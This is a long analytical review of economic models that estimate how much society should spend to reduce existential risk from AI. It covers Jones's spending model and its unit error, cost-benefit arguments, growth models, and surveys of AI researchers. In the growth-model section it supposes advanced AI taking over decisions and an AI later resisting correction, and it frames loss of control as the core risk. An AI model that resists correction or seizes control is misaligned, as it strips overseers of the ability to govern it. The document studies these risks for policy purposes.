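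Jones sets income for the whole ten-year period at 1, so in a footnote he puts one year's GDP at 1/T, or 0.1. But the willingness to pay of 0.6 is 0.6 of a single year's GDP, so it should be 0.06 on the scale he uses for spending.

A person who gives up 15.8 percent of 56,000 dollars in annual consumption pays about 8,800 dollars a year, or 88,000 over ten years, to reduce the risk of death by a third of a percentage point. At 7.5 million dollars per life, that reduction is worth 25,000 dollars, so nobody following Jones's own rule would pay for it. His August 2025 slides have the same problem. In their central case, spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. A year of consumption costs 56,000 dollars, while the quarter-point reduction is worth about 19,000.

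When the units match, the first dollar spent returns 42 cents and the optimal amount to spend is zero. The table shows the same calculation for every variation that Jones reports.

| Assumption changed | Jones's optimum, share of GDP | Return on the first dollar, in matching units |
|---|---|---|
| None (central case) | 15.8% | $0.42 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | $0.21 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | $0.85 |
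| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9% | $0.17 |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | $0.68 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | $0.14 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | $0.98 |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | $0.21 |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | $0.63 |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | $0.52 |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | $0.26 |
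| One future generation counts | 29.5% | $1.55 |

Spending is justified only in the last row, where the optimal amount falls from 29.5 percent to about 5 percent of GDP. In a rough recalculation of the simulations, the best amount is zero in about 85 percent of runs, up from a third.

Three of Jones's claims do not follow from a 1 percent risk and the effectiveness he assumes. He told Gilson that people need not believe in a 90 percent chance of disaster, because even 1 percent would justify action on a large economic scale. In his slides, he called 100 billion dollars a year straightforward to justify. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), repeats the claim about 1 percent of GDP.

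The same spending figures would follow from a higher risk. In the central case, the mismatch has the same effect as multiplying the risk by ten. Someone who puts the chance of extinction in the next decade at 10 percent can therefore keep the 15.8 percent figure, while someone who puts it at 5 percent should spend 8.3 percent. The threshold for spending anything rises from 0.24 to about 2.4 percent. Most published estimates cover more than a decade, so they are hard to compare with this threshold. Hilton's 10 percent was for a century, or about 1 percent per decade if spread evenly, though people who expect very powerful AI soon would put much more of the risk in the next ten years.

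The claims would also follow if money worked better, but only up to a point. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains Gordon and Loeb's 2002 result that, under broad assumptions, an organisation should never spend more on information security than about 37 percent of the loss it expects without protection. The same limit applies to Jones's curve. If the first dollar returns k dollars, and we ignore that consumption becomes more valuable as people give more of it up, the best budget is ln(k)/k of the avoidable loss. That fraction peaks at 1/e, or about 37 percent, when k is about 2.7. The avoidable loss in the central case is 0.61 of a year's consumption, so the most that any level of effectiveness could justify is about 0.22 of a year's consumption. Spread over ten years, that is 2.2 percent of consumption annually, or about 420 billion dollars a year for the United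 States. Over the same ten years, Jones's 15.8 percent would add up to more than twice the entire avoidable loss.

### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones begins with the pandemic, when Americans cut back on work, travel and shopping in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent, and the country lost almost 4 percent of GDP. He suggests that if they would give up that much to reduce a 0.3 percent mortality risk, they should be willing to give up at least as much for a danger that many experts think is larger.

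He concedes that the analogy has many limitations. The pandemic was short, and he sees little reason to think that 4 percent was the right amount. The difference in length matters a great deal, because a loss of 4 percent for one year comes to 0.04 of a year's GDP, while 15.8 percent for ten years comes to 1.58. Jones's central case therefore involves 40 times the sacrifice for about three times the risk. Spending on a 1 percent risk in proportion to the pandemic would be about 13 percent of one year's GDP, or 1.3 percent a year for a decade. That is below the ceiling of 2.2 percent and close to Jones's more modest claim of 1 percent.

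The 0.3 percent also understates δ₀, the risk in the model if nobody does anything, because more people would have died if Americans had not stayed at home. They therefore got more for their 4 percent of GDP than the comparison implies. In earlier work, Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that avoiding the pandemic altogether would have been worth 28 percent of GDP, seven times the actual loss, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44 percent.

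Chevalier adds that people who stayed home mostly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. The pandemic therefore shows what people will give up for a benefit they can largely keep, whereas most of the benefit of AI safety goes to others.

Lashkari finds the comparison with Covid-19 difficult because the pandemic caused deaths that doctors could count, and everyone understood what the precautions were and what they cost. The threat from AI is more speculative, and it is less clear what investing against it would involve. He suggests climate change as another parallel. Its trends are more predictable and its disasters more concrete, yet he estimates that the United States currently spends only about 0.6 to 1.2 percent, presumably of GDP, on prevention. That is well below Jones's central case but far above what the world spends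 on AI safety.

### What the model leaves out

Jones treats safety as something to buy while AI develops at its own pace. Lashkari questions whether safety can be separated from the pace of development, because most measures AI researchers have proposed for reducing catastrophic risk would also affect how fast or in what way companies build AI. If the best protection is to slow down, the main loss is the delay to new medicines and higher incomes, which a research budget doesn't include. Jones's slides list slowing down, and concentrating on narrow systems for purposes such as medical research, among the possible strategies, but his x includes only money.

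There may also be a limit to how much money an industry can use in a short time. Lashkari noted that all American investment in AI came to about 1 percent of GDP when he wrote. Safety spending at Jones's minimum would have roughly equaled that investment, and in the central case it would have been about sixteen times as large.

Lashkari's other objections concern how people should decide when they know so little. The person in Jones's model knows the probabilities and maximises the average outcome. A more cautious person might consider every plausible version of δ(x) and choose the budget that does best in the worst of them. This approach raises spending if the worst case is a high risk that money can reduce, but it leads to spending nothing if the worst case is a risk that no amount of money can reduce.

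The model also allows only one spending decision, whereas a real government could spend a little now, learn how dangerous AI is and how well safety research works, and then adjust. This favours starting with a moderate budget for research that would settle the uncertain values, especially φ and ξ, before committing to hundreds of billions. The argument is weaker if AI could become dangerous before that research produces results.

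Lashkari also asks whether private decisions about AI are inefficient and what the spillovers are. The model cannot be used to answer these questions, but Jones has little doubt that the spillovers are huge, and he asks whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research.

### Ordinary government rules

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* reaches a similar conclusion with simpler arithmetic and consistent units. It addresses longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well. They often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would justify taxing the present generation heavily for tiny reductions in risk, which no democratic government could sustain. They therefore favour the cost-benefit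 rules that governments already apply to road safety and pollution.

They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using estimates mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the risk from all three at 17 percent or more over the next century, or about 1.85 percent per decade if it is constant. That gives an average American about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The 1 percent figure happens to equal Jones's central risk, though AI accounts for only part of it.

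Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets all the benefit ten years later, and they discount at 7 percent a year, the highest rate in official guidance. The benefit is still $646 billion, or 1.6 times the cost.

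They consider these assumptions deliberately harsh. Their best guess is that the package would reduce the risk by 0.5 points, which raises the ratio above 5. With the department's main value of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 percent, the ratio exceeds 20. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would belong to Americans already alive, so even the harshest version passes the cost-benefit test without counting any benefit to later generations.

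The result depends heavily on the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a great many worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar and acknowledge that a full defence would take more space than they have. Their estimate is still much more optimistic than Jones's. At their package's rate, 1 trillion dollars would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. In Jones's central case, the same reduction costs a year of GDP, nearly 30 trillion dollars. The two analyses value lives in much the same way and start from much the same risk, so they disagree mostly about how much spending reduces the risk.

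If AI safety spending were as effective as Shulman and Thornley expect their package to be, Jones's model, in matching units, would imply spending roughly 2 percent of consumption a year, or between 300 and 400 billion dollars. That would support his headline figure of at least 1 percent of GDP. But the package is a poor guide to AI, because the great majority of its cost is for defence against pandemics. It includes nearly 180 billion dollars for biological defence programmes in the Biden administration's budget, and more than 120 billion for a network to look for new pathogens in wastewater. Some of that spending would help against another disease like Covid-19, so justifying it doesn't require forecasting anything unprecedented.

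Shulman and Thornley allow up to 10 billion dollars over ten years, or 1 billion a year, for AI safety and governance research. This is what they think the work might cost, not an estimate of the optimal amount. The annual figure is about 1/300 of Jones's 1 percent of GDP, and donors alone expect to give more than 1 billion dollars in 2026. On the harsh assumptions, the 10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. A government can accept this argument without accepting any of the percentages in Jones's paper.

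### Counting other people

Jones's central case assumes a selfish person who gives no weight to the other people who would survive. Jones relaxes this assumption by adding one future generation, and Tom Houlden has explored other kinds of altruism. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), written for readers in the effective altruism movement, extends Jones's earlier paper on whether to deploy risky AI. Houlden later found an error in his code, and the corrected version recommends pausing AI in some cases where the original did not.

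Houlden's extension of the spending model adds foreign aid that saves lives as a third use of income. Rich countries already give up some consumption to save strangers abroad. Reducing the risk of extinction also has some small probability of saving around 8 billion strangers, so a country that pays for aid should be willing to pay for AI safety on the same grounds. When Houlden sets the strength of this altruism to match aid budgets, Jones's rough estimate of 1.8 percent of GDP rises to about 4 percent.

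The argument requires only consistency, so it may persuade officials who have no interest in future generations. But it could also count against AI safety, because a country that cares about strangers' lives wherever it can save them should spend its money where each life costs least to save. Houlden's model implies the same for a very altruistic person. There are decades of evidence on what it costs to save a life through aid, while the estimate for AI safety again depends on a guess about how much of the risk a dollar removes.

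### Can the value of a statistical life price extinction?

All of these calculations take a number from one setting and apply it to another. US agencies estimate the value of a statistical life mainly from the extra wages people accept for dangerous jobs, and researchers also look at what people pay for bicycle helmets and smoke alarms. These choices often change the risk of death by around 1 in 10,000. Jones applies the result to a risk that is a hundred times as large and would kill everybody at once.

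The size of the risk is the less serious problem. Someone might pay 1,000 dollars to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, but hardly anyone has the 10 million dollars it would take to avoid certain death at the same rate, so at some point willingness to pay must stop rising in proportion to the risk. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk would take 100,000 dollars, which is nearly two years of average consumption and which many households could raise only over a long period. Jones partly allows for this through θ, which makes each further dollar harder to give up in his model. Shulman and Thornley's cautious case relies less on applying the rate to large risks, because their package would lower each American's risk by only about 5.5 in 10,000.

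It is harder to say whether everyone's death is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Adding up individual values makes a 1 percent chance of killing all 340 million Americans as bad as the certain death of 3.4 million, since both come to 34 trillion dollars. Many people would not regard these as equivalent. Extinction would also end every family, language and institution, and would prevent all later generations from existing. Wages for dangerous jobs don't reflect any of these losses, which suggests that the sum is too low. But Chevalier notes that some philosophers doubt extinction is bad at all, and that the public may see it as less bad than the separate deaths added together. Lashkari also puts a question mark on the equation between human extinction and the death of all individuals.

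Chevalier uses asteroid defence to estimate what a society actually pays to reduce a risk like that from AI. A large asteroid could also kill everybody, and a country that deflects one protects other countries too. She estimates the annual risk of a collision fatal to the United States, or to a substantial part of it, at 2.4 in a million. She guesses that the programme that began in 2015, and deflected a harmless asteroid in a 2022 test, has permanently halved that risk at a cost of about $3 billion. On these figures, the spending reduced each American's risk over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That implies a value of about $750,000 per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses.

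Chevalier calls these figures rough, and some of her choices affect the answer. Nearly half of the risk comes from smaller asteroids that would destroy a city, but the calculation treats them as if they would kill everyone. Leaving them out raises the implied value to about 1.2 million dollars. The implied value would rise further if engineers get less for each additional dollar or if monitoring costs more than she allows, but it would probably still be well below the official figure.

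Americans may care about preventing extinction even though their government spends little on asteroid defence. In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, 60 percent of adults said asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9 percent said NASA should not do it. Chevalier suggests that people may value survival highly but find very small probabilities hard to judge, and so put little pressure on politicians to spend more. Her calculation cannot distinguish this explanation from the possibility that people place a lower value on survival. It does show that the official values of life used for road and air safety poorly predict what a government will spend to prevent extinction.

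Shulman and Thornley's case rests on ordinary government rules, and valuing a life at 750,000 dollars tests it severely. At that value, their 400 billion dollar package would bring benefits of about 70 billion dollars on their harshest assumptions, well below its cost, and about 510 billion on their most favourable ones, which is enough to pass narrowly. Even on the harshest assumptions, their 10 billion dollars for AI would be worth spending if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 7,000.

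## Growth models: where the figures in trillions come from

The value of a statistical life covers the loss of people's ordinary lives but leaves out the wealth that advanced AI might create, which extinction would also destroy. Growth models add that wealth and count it for all time, and they produce the largest sums in the debate. In Growiec and Prettner's model, people would permanently give up seven-eighths of their consumption to remove a 10 percent risk of extinction. Even without unusual growth, they would give up about two-thirds. But the model doesn't specify how spending affects risk, so its figures are upper limits on spending and can't serve as budgets.

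### Safe and risky versions of the same future

Growiec and Prettner assume the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. While people still make the important decisions, the economy in their model grows by 1.75 percent a year, roughly its historical rate, because slow human decisions limit everything else. Growth could reach 20 to 30 percent a year, the historical pace of growth in computing capacity, but only if AI takes over those decisions, which is also what creates the danger.

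The danger depends on four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the outset (p₃), and that an AI with good goals later resists correction when circumstances change (p₄). Together they give

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If each of the four parts is 50 percent, the result is 19 percent. Growiec and Prettner know of no expert who has estimated them separately, so they choose values that reproduce well-known people's overall estimates.

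They then imagine a planner who adds up humanity's satisfaction over all future years, giving less weight to later years. The planner compares a safe, fast-growing world with one that grows just as fast but may end, and with one where AI never takes over. The comparison shows how much risk the planner would tolerate to get the growth, and how much he would pay to remove the risk if nobody can stop AI.

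With risk aversion of 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent and growth of 30 percent, the planner accepts at most a 0.28 percent chance of immediate extinction. (The paper gives this as 0.0028 percent in one place, but its table lists a probability of 0.0028 and its discussion uses 0.28 percent.) If extinction is certain to happen eventually, the planner goes ahead only if it happens at least 196 years after the takeover.

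### The share of consumption people would give up

Growiec and Prettner measure willingness to pay as the largest share of consumption that people in the safe world could lose every year, forever, and still be as well off as people in the risky world. They calculate this only for log utility (θ = 1), where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. They regard the results as lower bounds because most estimates of risk aversion are above 1.

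The table gives their results for 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, and the range across all 20 combinations of growth and discount rates they tried. The dollar amounts are these shares multiplied by American consumption in 2023, about 18.8 trillion dollars.

| Danger removed | Share given up each year | Range across 20 combinations | US equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain extinction 100 years after takeover | 92% | 11% to almost 100% | $17.3tn |
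| 10% chance of immediate extinction | 87.5% | 69% to almost 100% | $16.4tn |
| 10% chance of immediate extinction, then 10% chance after 50 years | 93.9% | 72% to almost 100% | $17.6tn |
| 1% chance of immediate extinction, then 1% chance after 50 years | 24.9% | 12% to 98% | $4.7tn |

Growiec and Prettner report only one of these dollar figures, $17.3 trillion. It is what Americans would pay to avoid certain extinction in 100 years, not a 10 percent or 1 percent risk of it, and it assumes that every country contributes in proportion to its consumption.

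Their claim that people would give up at least 10 percent of consumption refers to the last row, and it holds in all 20 combinations. The values in the first row vary much more. At 5 percent growth and a 5 percent discount rate, the planner would pay only 11 percent of consumption to prevent the certain death of everyone 100 years from now, because events that far away hardly count at that discount rate.

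### Reproducing one entry

The 87.5 percent is easy to rebuild. With log utility, satisfaction in year t is ln C₀ + gt, where C₀ is consumption at the start and g is growth. Discounted at rate ρ and added up for ever, this comes to ln C₀/ρ + g/ρ². An immediate extinction risk of p destroys a fraction p of that total. A person who keeps only a share k of consumption loses −ln k of satisfaction every year, or −ln k/ρ in all. The two losses are equal when

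k = exp(−p(ln C₀ + g/ρ)).

Here p is 0.1 and g/ρ is 10. The published value for the share kept is 0.1255, which requires C₀ to be about 47,000 (ln C₀ ≈ 10.76).

This value is a reconstruction, since Growiec and Prettner say only that C₀ is today's consumption, but it also reproduces their entries for extinction in 100 years and for the two 1 percent risks. Their printed formula starts from the welfare of a world without a takeover, but the numbers match only if it starts from the welfare of the safe, fast-growing world, which their verbal definition also uses.

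The value of C₀ matters because with log utility, a year of life is worth ln C₀ years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner's planner therefore values it at almost 11 years of consumption. Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal article 2024) uses 6. It spreads the usual 10 million dollars for a statistical life over 40 remaining years, which gives 250,000 dollars a year, and divides that by annual consumption of about 40,000 dollars. The next table applies both values to the reconstructed formula, with a 3 percent discount rate.

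| Growth after takeover | 10% risk, year of life worth 10.76 | 10% risk, year of life worth 6 | 1% risk, year of life worth 10.76 | 1% risk, year of life worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 87.5% | 80% | 19% | 15% |
| 5% | 71% | 54% | 12% | 7% |
| 1.75% | 68% | 48% | 11% | 6% |
| None | 66% | 45% | 10% | 6% |

The size of the risk has the largest effect on these figures, and growth has a smaller one. Even if the economy never grew again, people would give up 6 percent of their consumption to remove a 1 percent risk, if a year of life is worth what Jones assumes. For the United States, that is about 1.1 trillion dollars a year. Anyone who puts the risk at 1 percent and counts the whole future at a 3 percent discount rate will therefore get a figure in the trillions without predicting explosive growth.

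This also fits the cost-benefit calculation in Jones's later paper on spending. Six percent of consumption forever, discounted at 3 percent, is worth two years of consumption today. In that paper's central case, removing the whole 1 percent risk would be worth about 1.2 years. The growth model gives a higher figure mainly because it counts everyone who will ever live, while the person in Jones's central case considers only himself.

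Rapid growth explains how people could bear to give up 87.5 percent of their consumption. An economy that grows by 30 percent a year doubles in a little over two years. People who kept only an eighth of their consumption would be back at today's standard of living within seven years, and would be far richer soon afterwards.

### Why these shares are not budgets

In Growiec and Prettner's model, the planner cannot spend money to reduce the risk, so the 87.5 percent corresponds to the million dollars that the valley's residents would pay for a perfectly safe dam. Turning that figure into a budget would require a curve relating spending to risk, like the one Jones had to assume.

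Without such a curve, the model can still show how effective a given budget must be to be worthwhile. The least favourable version above assumes no growth and values a year of life at 6 years of consumption. Under those assumptions, if Americans alone paid 1.8 billion dollars (the amount donors expect to give in 2026) every year for ever, the money would be well spent if it lowered the risk of immediate extinction by about 1 in 63,000. This threshold is more useful than the figures in trillions, because a sceptic can see exactly what he has to deny. Somebody who thinks safety research does nothing, or brings dangerous systems closer, can still reject the spending.

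The payments are also oddly timed, since they begin on the day of the takeover and never stop. Yet Growiec and Prettner argue that people must solve alignment before that day, because afterwards they can no longer interfere. Society would have to spend the money earlier, while the economy was still growing at its ordinary rate. This does not reduce its willingness to pay. If people made all their payments for removing a 1 percent risk in the ten years before the takeover, the reconstructed formula implies that they would give up about 45 percent of consumption a year, compared with 19 percent a year for ever.

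A more serious problem is whose beliefs the 10 percent minimum represents. Growiec and Prettner say that it holds even for the low estimate of Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who considers the danger negligible. But their illustration of his view gives transformative AI a 50 percent chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 1 percent chance of taking over. The two 1 percent risks apply only if AI both arrives and takes over, so the overall chance of doom is 0.01 percent. A planner who held those beliefs and had to start paying before knowing whether AI would take over would give up about 0.14 percent of consumption rather than 24.9 percent. In the United States this is about 27 billion dollars a year, around 1/170 of the 4.7 trillion in the table. It is still 15 times what donors expect to give worldwide in 2026, though it too is an upper limit.

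### Why risk aversion matters so much

Growiec and Prettner use a standard utility function,

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ),

which becomes ln C when θ is 1. If θ is 1 or less, satisfaction has no upper limit, and a rich enough future can compensate for almost any gamble. If θ is above 1, satisfaction can never exceed 1/(θ − 1), however rich people become.

If θ = 2, utility is 1 − 1/C. At a consumption level of 7, utility is 6/7 and a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, as Jones assumes. Infinite consumption would raise utility only to 1. The highest acceptable risk of death for that gain is 1 in 7, because a 6/7 chance of utility 1 is worth the same as a certain utility of 6/7. But with 2 percent growth and the discounting in Jones's model, ordinary growth would deliver half the gain even without the AI. The acceptable risk therefore falls to 1 in 14, or 7.1 percent, which is the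 figure Jones reports for an AI that makes consumption infinite overnight.

His other results show the same pattern. Each entry is the largest one-off extinction risk his planner would accept in exchange for AI's benefits.

| Risk aversion (θ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

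Jones also considers an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent for each year it runs, with a 1 percent risk of extinction per year. A planner with log utility runs it for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the accumulated risk of extinction reaches one in three. With θ = 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the accumulated risk is 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, neither planner runs the AI at all.

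Jones says the risks he assumes are made up, and he does not claim to know whether AI development should stop. His model also assumes that society can make this decision collectively, which a forum post, *modifying jones ai dilemma model*, calls "a big if". People would disagree about the decision, since in Jones's model the poor are more willing to gamble than the rich, because extra consumption is worth more to them and they have less to lose.

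The last column of the table is the main exception to his cautious results. Longer life doesn't lose its value as people get richer, so a planner who would accept a 4.9 percent risk for wealth alone would accept 29 percent if AI also doubled life expectancy to 200 years. Giving up AI would then be a much greater loss. This also strengthens the case for spending on safety instead, because removing the risk while keeping AI would secure the longer lives as well as the wealth.

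These models differ widely in how much risk they treat as acceptable. Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts a 0.28 percent risk with θ = 1.5 and growth of 30 percent. Jones's planner accepts 4.9 percent, despite being more risk-averse and gaining only 10 percent growth from AI. Most of the gap comes from C₀. Jones adjusts his utility function for each θ so that a year of life is always worth 6 years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner appear to keep C₀ at 47,000 throughout, an assumption that also reproduces their results for θ = 1.5 and θ = 2. At θ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption. If C₀ is in dollars, a statistical life is worth roughly $800 million, about 80 times the official American figure.

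Resetting C₀ so that a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption raises the tolerated risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent, so the claim that society should accept almost no risk depends on an extreme value of life. Willingness to pay remains high after the same correction. With θ = 1.5, people would still give up about 91 percent of consumption to remove a 10 percent risk and 34 percent to remove a 1 percent risk, because 30 percent growth soon makes the loss easy to bear.

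Growiec and Prettner warn that a single number, θ, has to describe both how people spread consumption over time and how much existential risk humanity should accept. These attitudes may differ, and economists have little evidence about the second. Growiec and Prettner also doubt that the eventual decision will reflect the average person's caution, because a few political leaders and company heads will probably make it, and their careers suggest an unusual appetite for risk.

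### The argument that faster growth is safer

Jones treats the world without advanced AI as safe, and so do Growiec and Prettner. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) does not, and without that assumption, slowing down could be more dangerous than going ahead. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens already threaten civilisation every year. If better technology will eventually make the world safe, the total risk depends partly on how long it takes to get there.

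Suppose civilisation must pass through a dangerous stage that lasts 50 years at the present speed of technological progress, with a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe each year. The total risk is nearly 10 percent. At twice the speed, the stage lasts 25 years and the total risk is about 5 percent, even though the worst technologies arrive sooner. If progress stops halfway, the 0.2 percent yearly risk continues forever, and a catastrophe becomes certain in the long run. In general, total risk is the sum of δ(A)/Ȧ over all levels of technology A, where δ(A) is the yearly risk at that level and Ȧ is the speed at which the world passes through it.

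Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add a planner who can trade consumption for safety. He consumes a fraction x of the most that technology allows and gives up the rest by spending it on protection or banning dangerous products. The yearly risk rises with technology and falls as he gives up more. While people are poor, they value extra consumption highly and accept new risks. As they get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they give up more for safety. Risk can therefore rise and then fall, a pattern called a Kuznets curve after a similar one that some economists see in pollution. Faster growth brings the safe period sooner. Even the expectation of growth helps, because a better future justifies more protection today.

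This suggests a more innocent reason for small safety budgets, since even a planner who makes no mistakes would spend little at first and much more later. That explanation would fit AI poorly if the danger arrived before the later spending. Eventual spending in this model is also no smaller than in Growiec and Prettner's. They point out that humanity survives in this model only if the share of output given up for safety approaches 100 percent fast enough.

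Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the argument holds only if the world is already on course to become safer and the acceleration applies equally to everything that affects the risk. They give an example in which protective measures improve at a fixed pace while dangerous technology speeds up. Without the speed-up, total risk is finite and humanity may survive, but with it catastrophe is certain. AI resembles this example if companies can speed up capability research with more chips while safety research still takes years of human thought. In that case, the argument supports speeding up safety research but not AI in general.

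The danger of losing control of AI may also come from building it rather than from living with it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk and compare it to Russian roulette. Pulling the trigger sooner does not change the odds, but never pulling it avoids the danger. If running several risky experiments at once is disproportionately dangerous, going faster increases the risk. The safest growth rate may then be limited, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk, according to a passage from the revised paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter. A positive growth rate for all technology is compatible with a pause in one dangerous branch of it, although the newsletter takes the passage as an argument against pausing.

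The harm from delaying AI depends partly on how much risk humanity faces from other causes. Growiec and Prettner cite Toby Ord's estimate of about a 17 percent chance of extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for around 10 percentage points. The remaining 7 points, spread evenly over a century, come to 0.07 points a year. A ten-year delay would then add roughly 0.7 points of risk from other causes, or less if some of that risk would have continued even with AI. Considering extinction risk alone, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by more than 0.7 points, though it would also postpone any cures and higher incomes that AI might bring.

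Not everyone accepts that wealth will make the world safe. According to a summary of his paper *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's first model, from 2020, made consumption the source of danger, when new technology is more likely to be. Richer people can choose to consume less, but that would not make a dangerous invention disappear. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their newer model, in which technology itself raises the risk, answers this objection. In the abstract of their December 2025 version, they still conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high.

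### Justified sums divided by actual spending

The table below divides the sums that these models and Jones's spending paper appear to justify by what the world has spent. All the justified sums are for the United States alone, so ratios for the world would be several times larger. The sums are based on American consumption in 2023 or GDP of about 29 trillion dollars, regardless of the year of the spending. The spending counts for 2026 are still mostly forecasts.

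The sums also measure different things. The percentages of GDP are Jones's published estimates of optimal spending, uncorrected for his mismatch of years and decades. The percentages of consumption and the 17.3 trillion dollars are the most that people would pay to remove the whole risk. None of the ratios is an estimate of how many times larger the budget should be.

| Annual sum for the US | What it is | Divided by $50M (2020) | Divided by $1.8bn (2026, central count) | Divided by the high and low counts for 2026 |
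|---|---|---|---|---|
| $27bn (0.14% of consumption) | Ceiling for a planner who puts the total risk at 0.01% | 540 | 15 | 9 to 77 |
| $290bn (1% of GDP) | Level that Jones's optimum reaches in most of his simulations | 6,000 | 160 | 90 to 830 |
| $1.9tn (10% of consumption) | Growiec and Prettner's minimum for two 1% risks after a takeover | 38,000 | 1,100 | 600 to 5,400 |
| $2.35tn (8.1% of GDP) | Average optimum in Jones's simulations | 47,000 | 1,300 | 760 to 6,700 |
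| $17.3tn (92% of consumption) | Ceiling for avoiding certain extinction in 100 years | 350,000 | 9,600 | 5,600 to 49,000 |

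## Surveys and research results: how large the risk is and how far money reduces it

Economists can justify almost any AI safety budget, from nothing to trillions of dollars, depending on what they assume about the size of the risk and the share of it that money can remove. Thousands of people have estimated the risk, and their estimates differ by a factor of several hundred. Nobody can observe how spending changes the chance of extinction, so all the evidence on that is indirect.

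### What AI researchers answer

The expert estimates that Jones cites come from AI Impacts' October 2023 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues for AI research. One version of the main question asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. The median was 10 percent for a version about people being unable to control advanced AI, and 5 percent for one that covered only the next hundred years.

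None of these versions gives the chance that AI kills everyone within about ten years, which is the number used in Jones's model. Two have no time limit, one covers a century, and all three include permanent disempowerment, which people might survive. A researcher who answers 5 percent may think the risk over the next decade is close to zero or close to 5 percent.

AI Impacts published the next edition in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. The median for the general question had doubled to 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. Across all three versions, half of the respondents gave at least 10 percent and a quarter gave at least 25 percent. The survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where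 AI Impacts finds its respondents.

Of the people AI Impacts wrote to, 15 percent replied in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024. If worried researchers are more likely to answer, the medians are too high. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them took the perspective of people who expect doom (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). A commenter on a forum copy of an AI Impacts post thought non-response made the survey weak evidence of what researchers in general believe.

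Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that 95 percent of those who answered anything in 2023 reached the final page. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5 percent among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so a surplus of people deeply worried about AI can't explain that figure. But people who have barely thought about a question may write "5 percent" when they only mean "unlikely".

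Survey results can vary enormously with who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports that the median answer to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey fell in the 40 to 60 percent range, among an audience that had chosen to attend. The wording of the question also matters. Portfolio mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. A person can, without contradiction, see a 10 percent chance of disaster and worry more about something else, but may then not put extinction first when deciding what to fund.

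### Experts and superforecasters

Forecasting tournaments give people more time to think and a reason to be accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions about politics and economics. Participants worked in teams, explained their forecasts in writing and could win prizes for good explanations. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. Extinction included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

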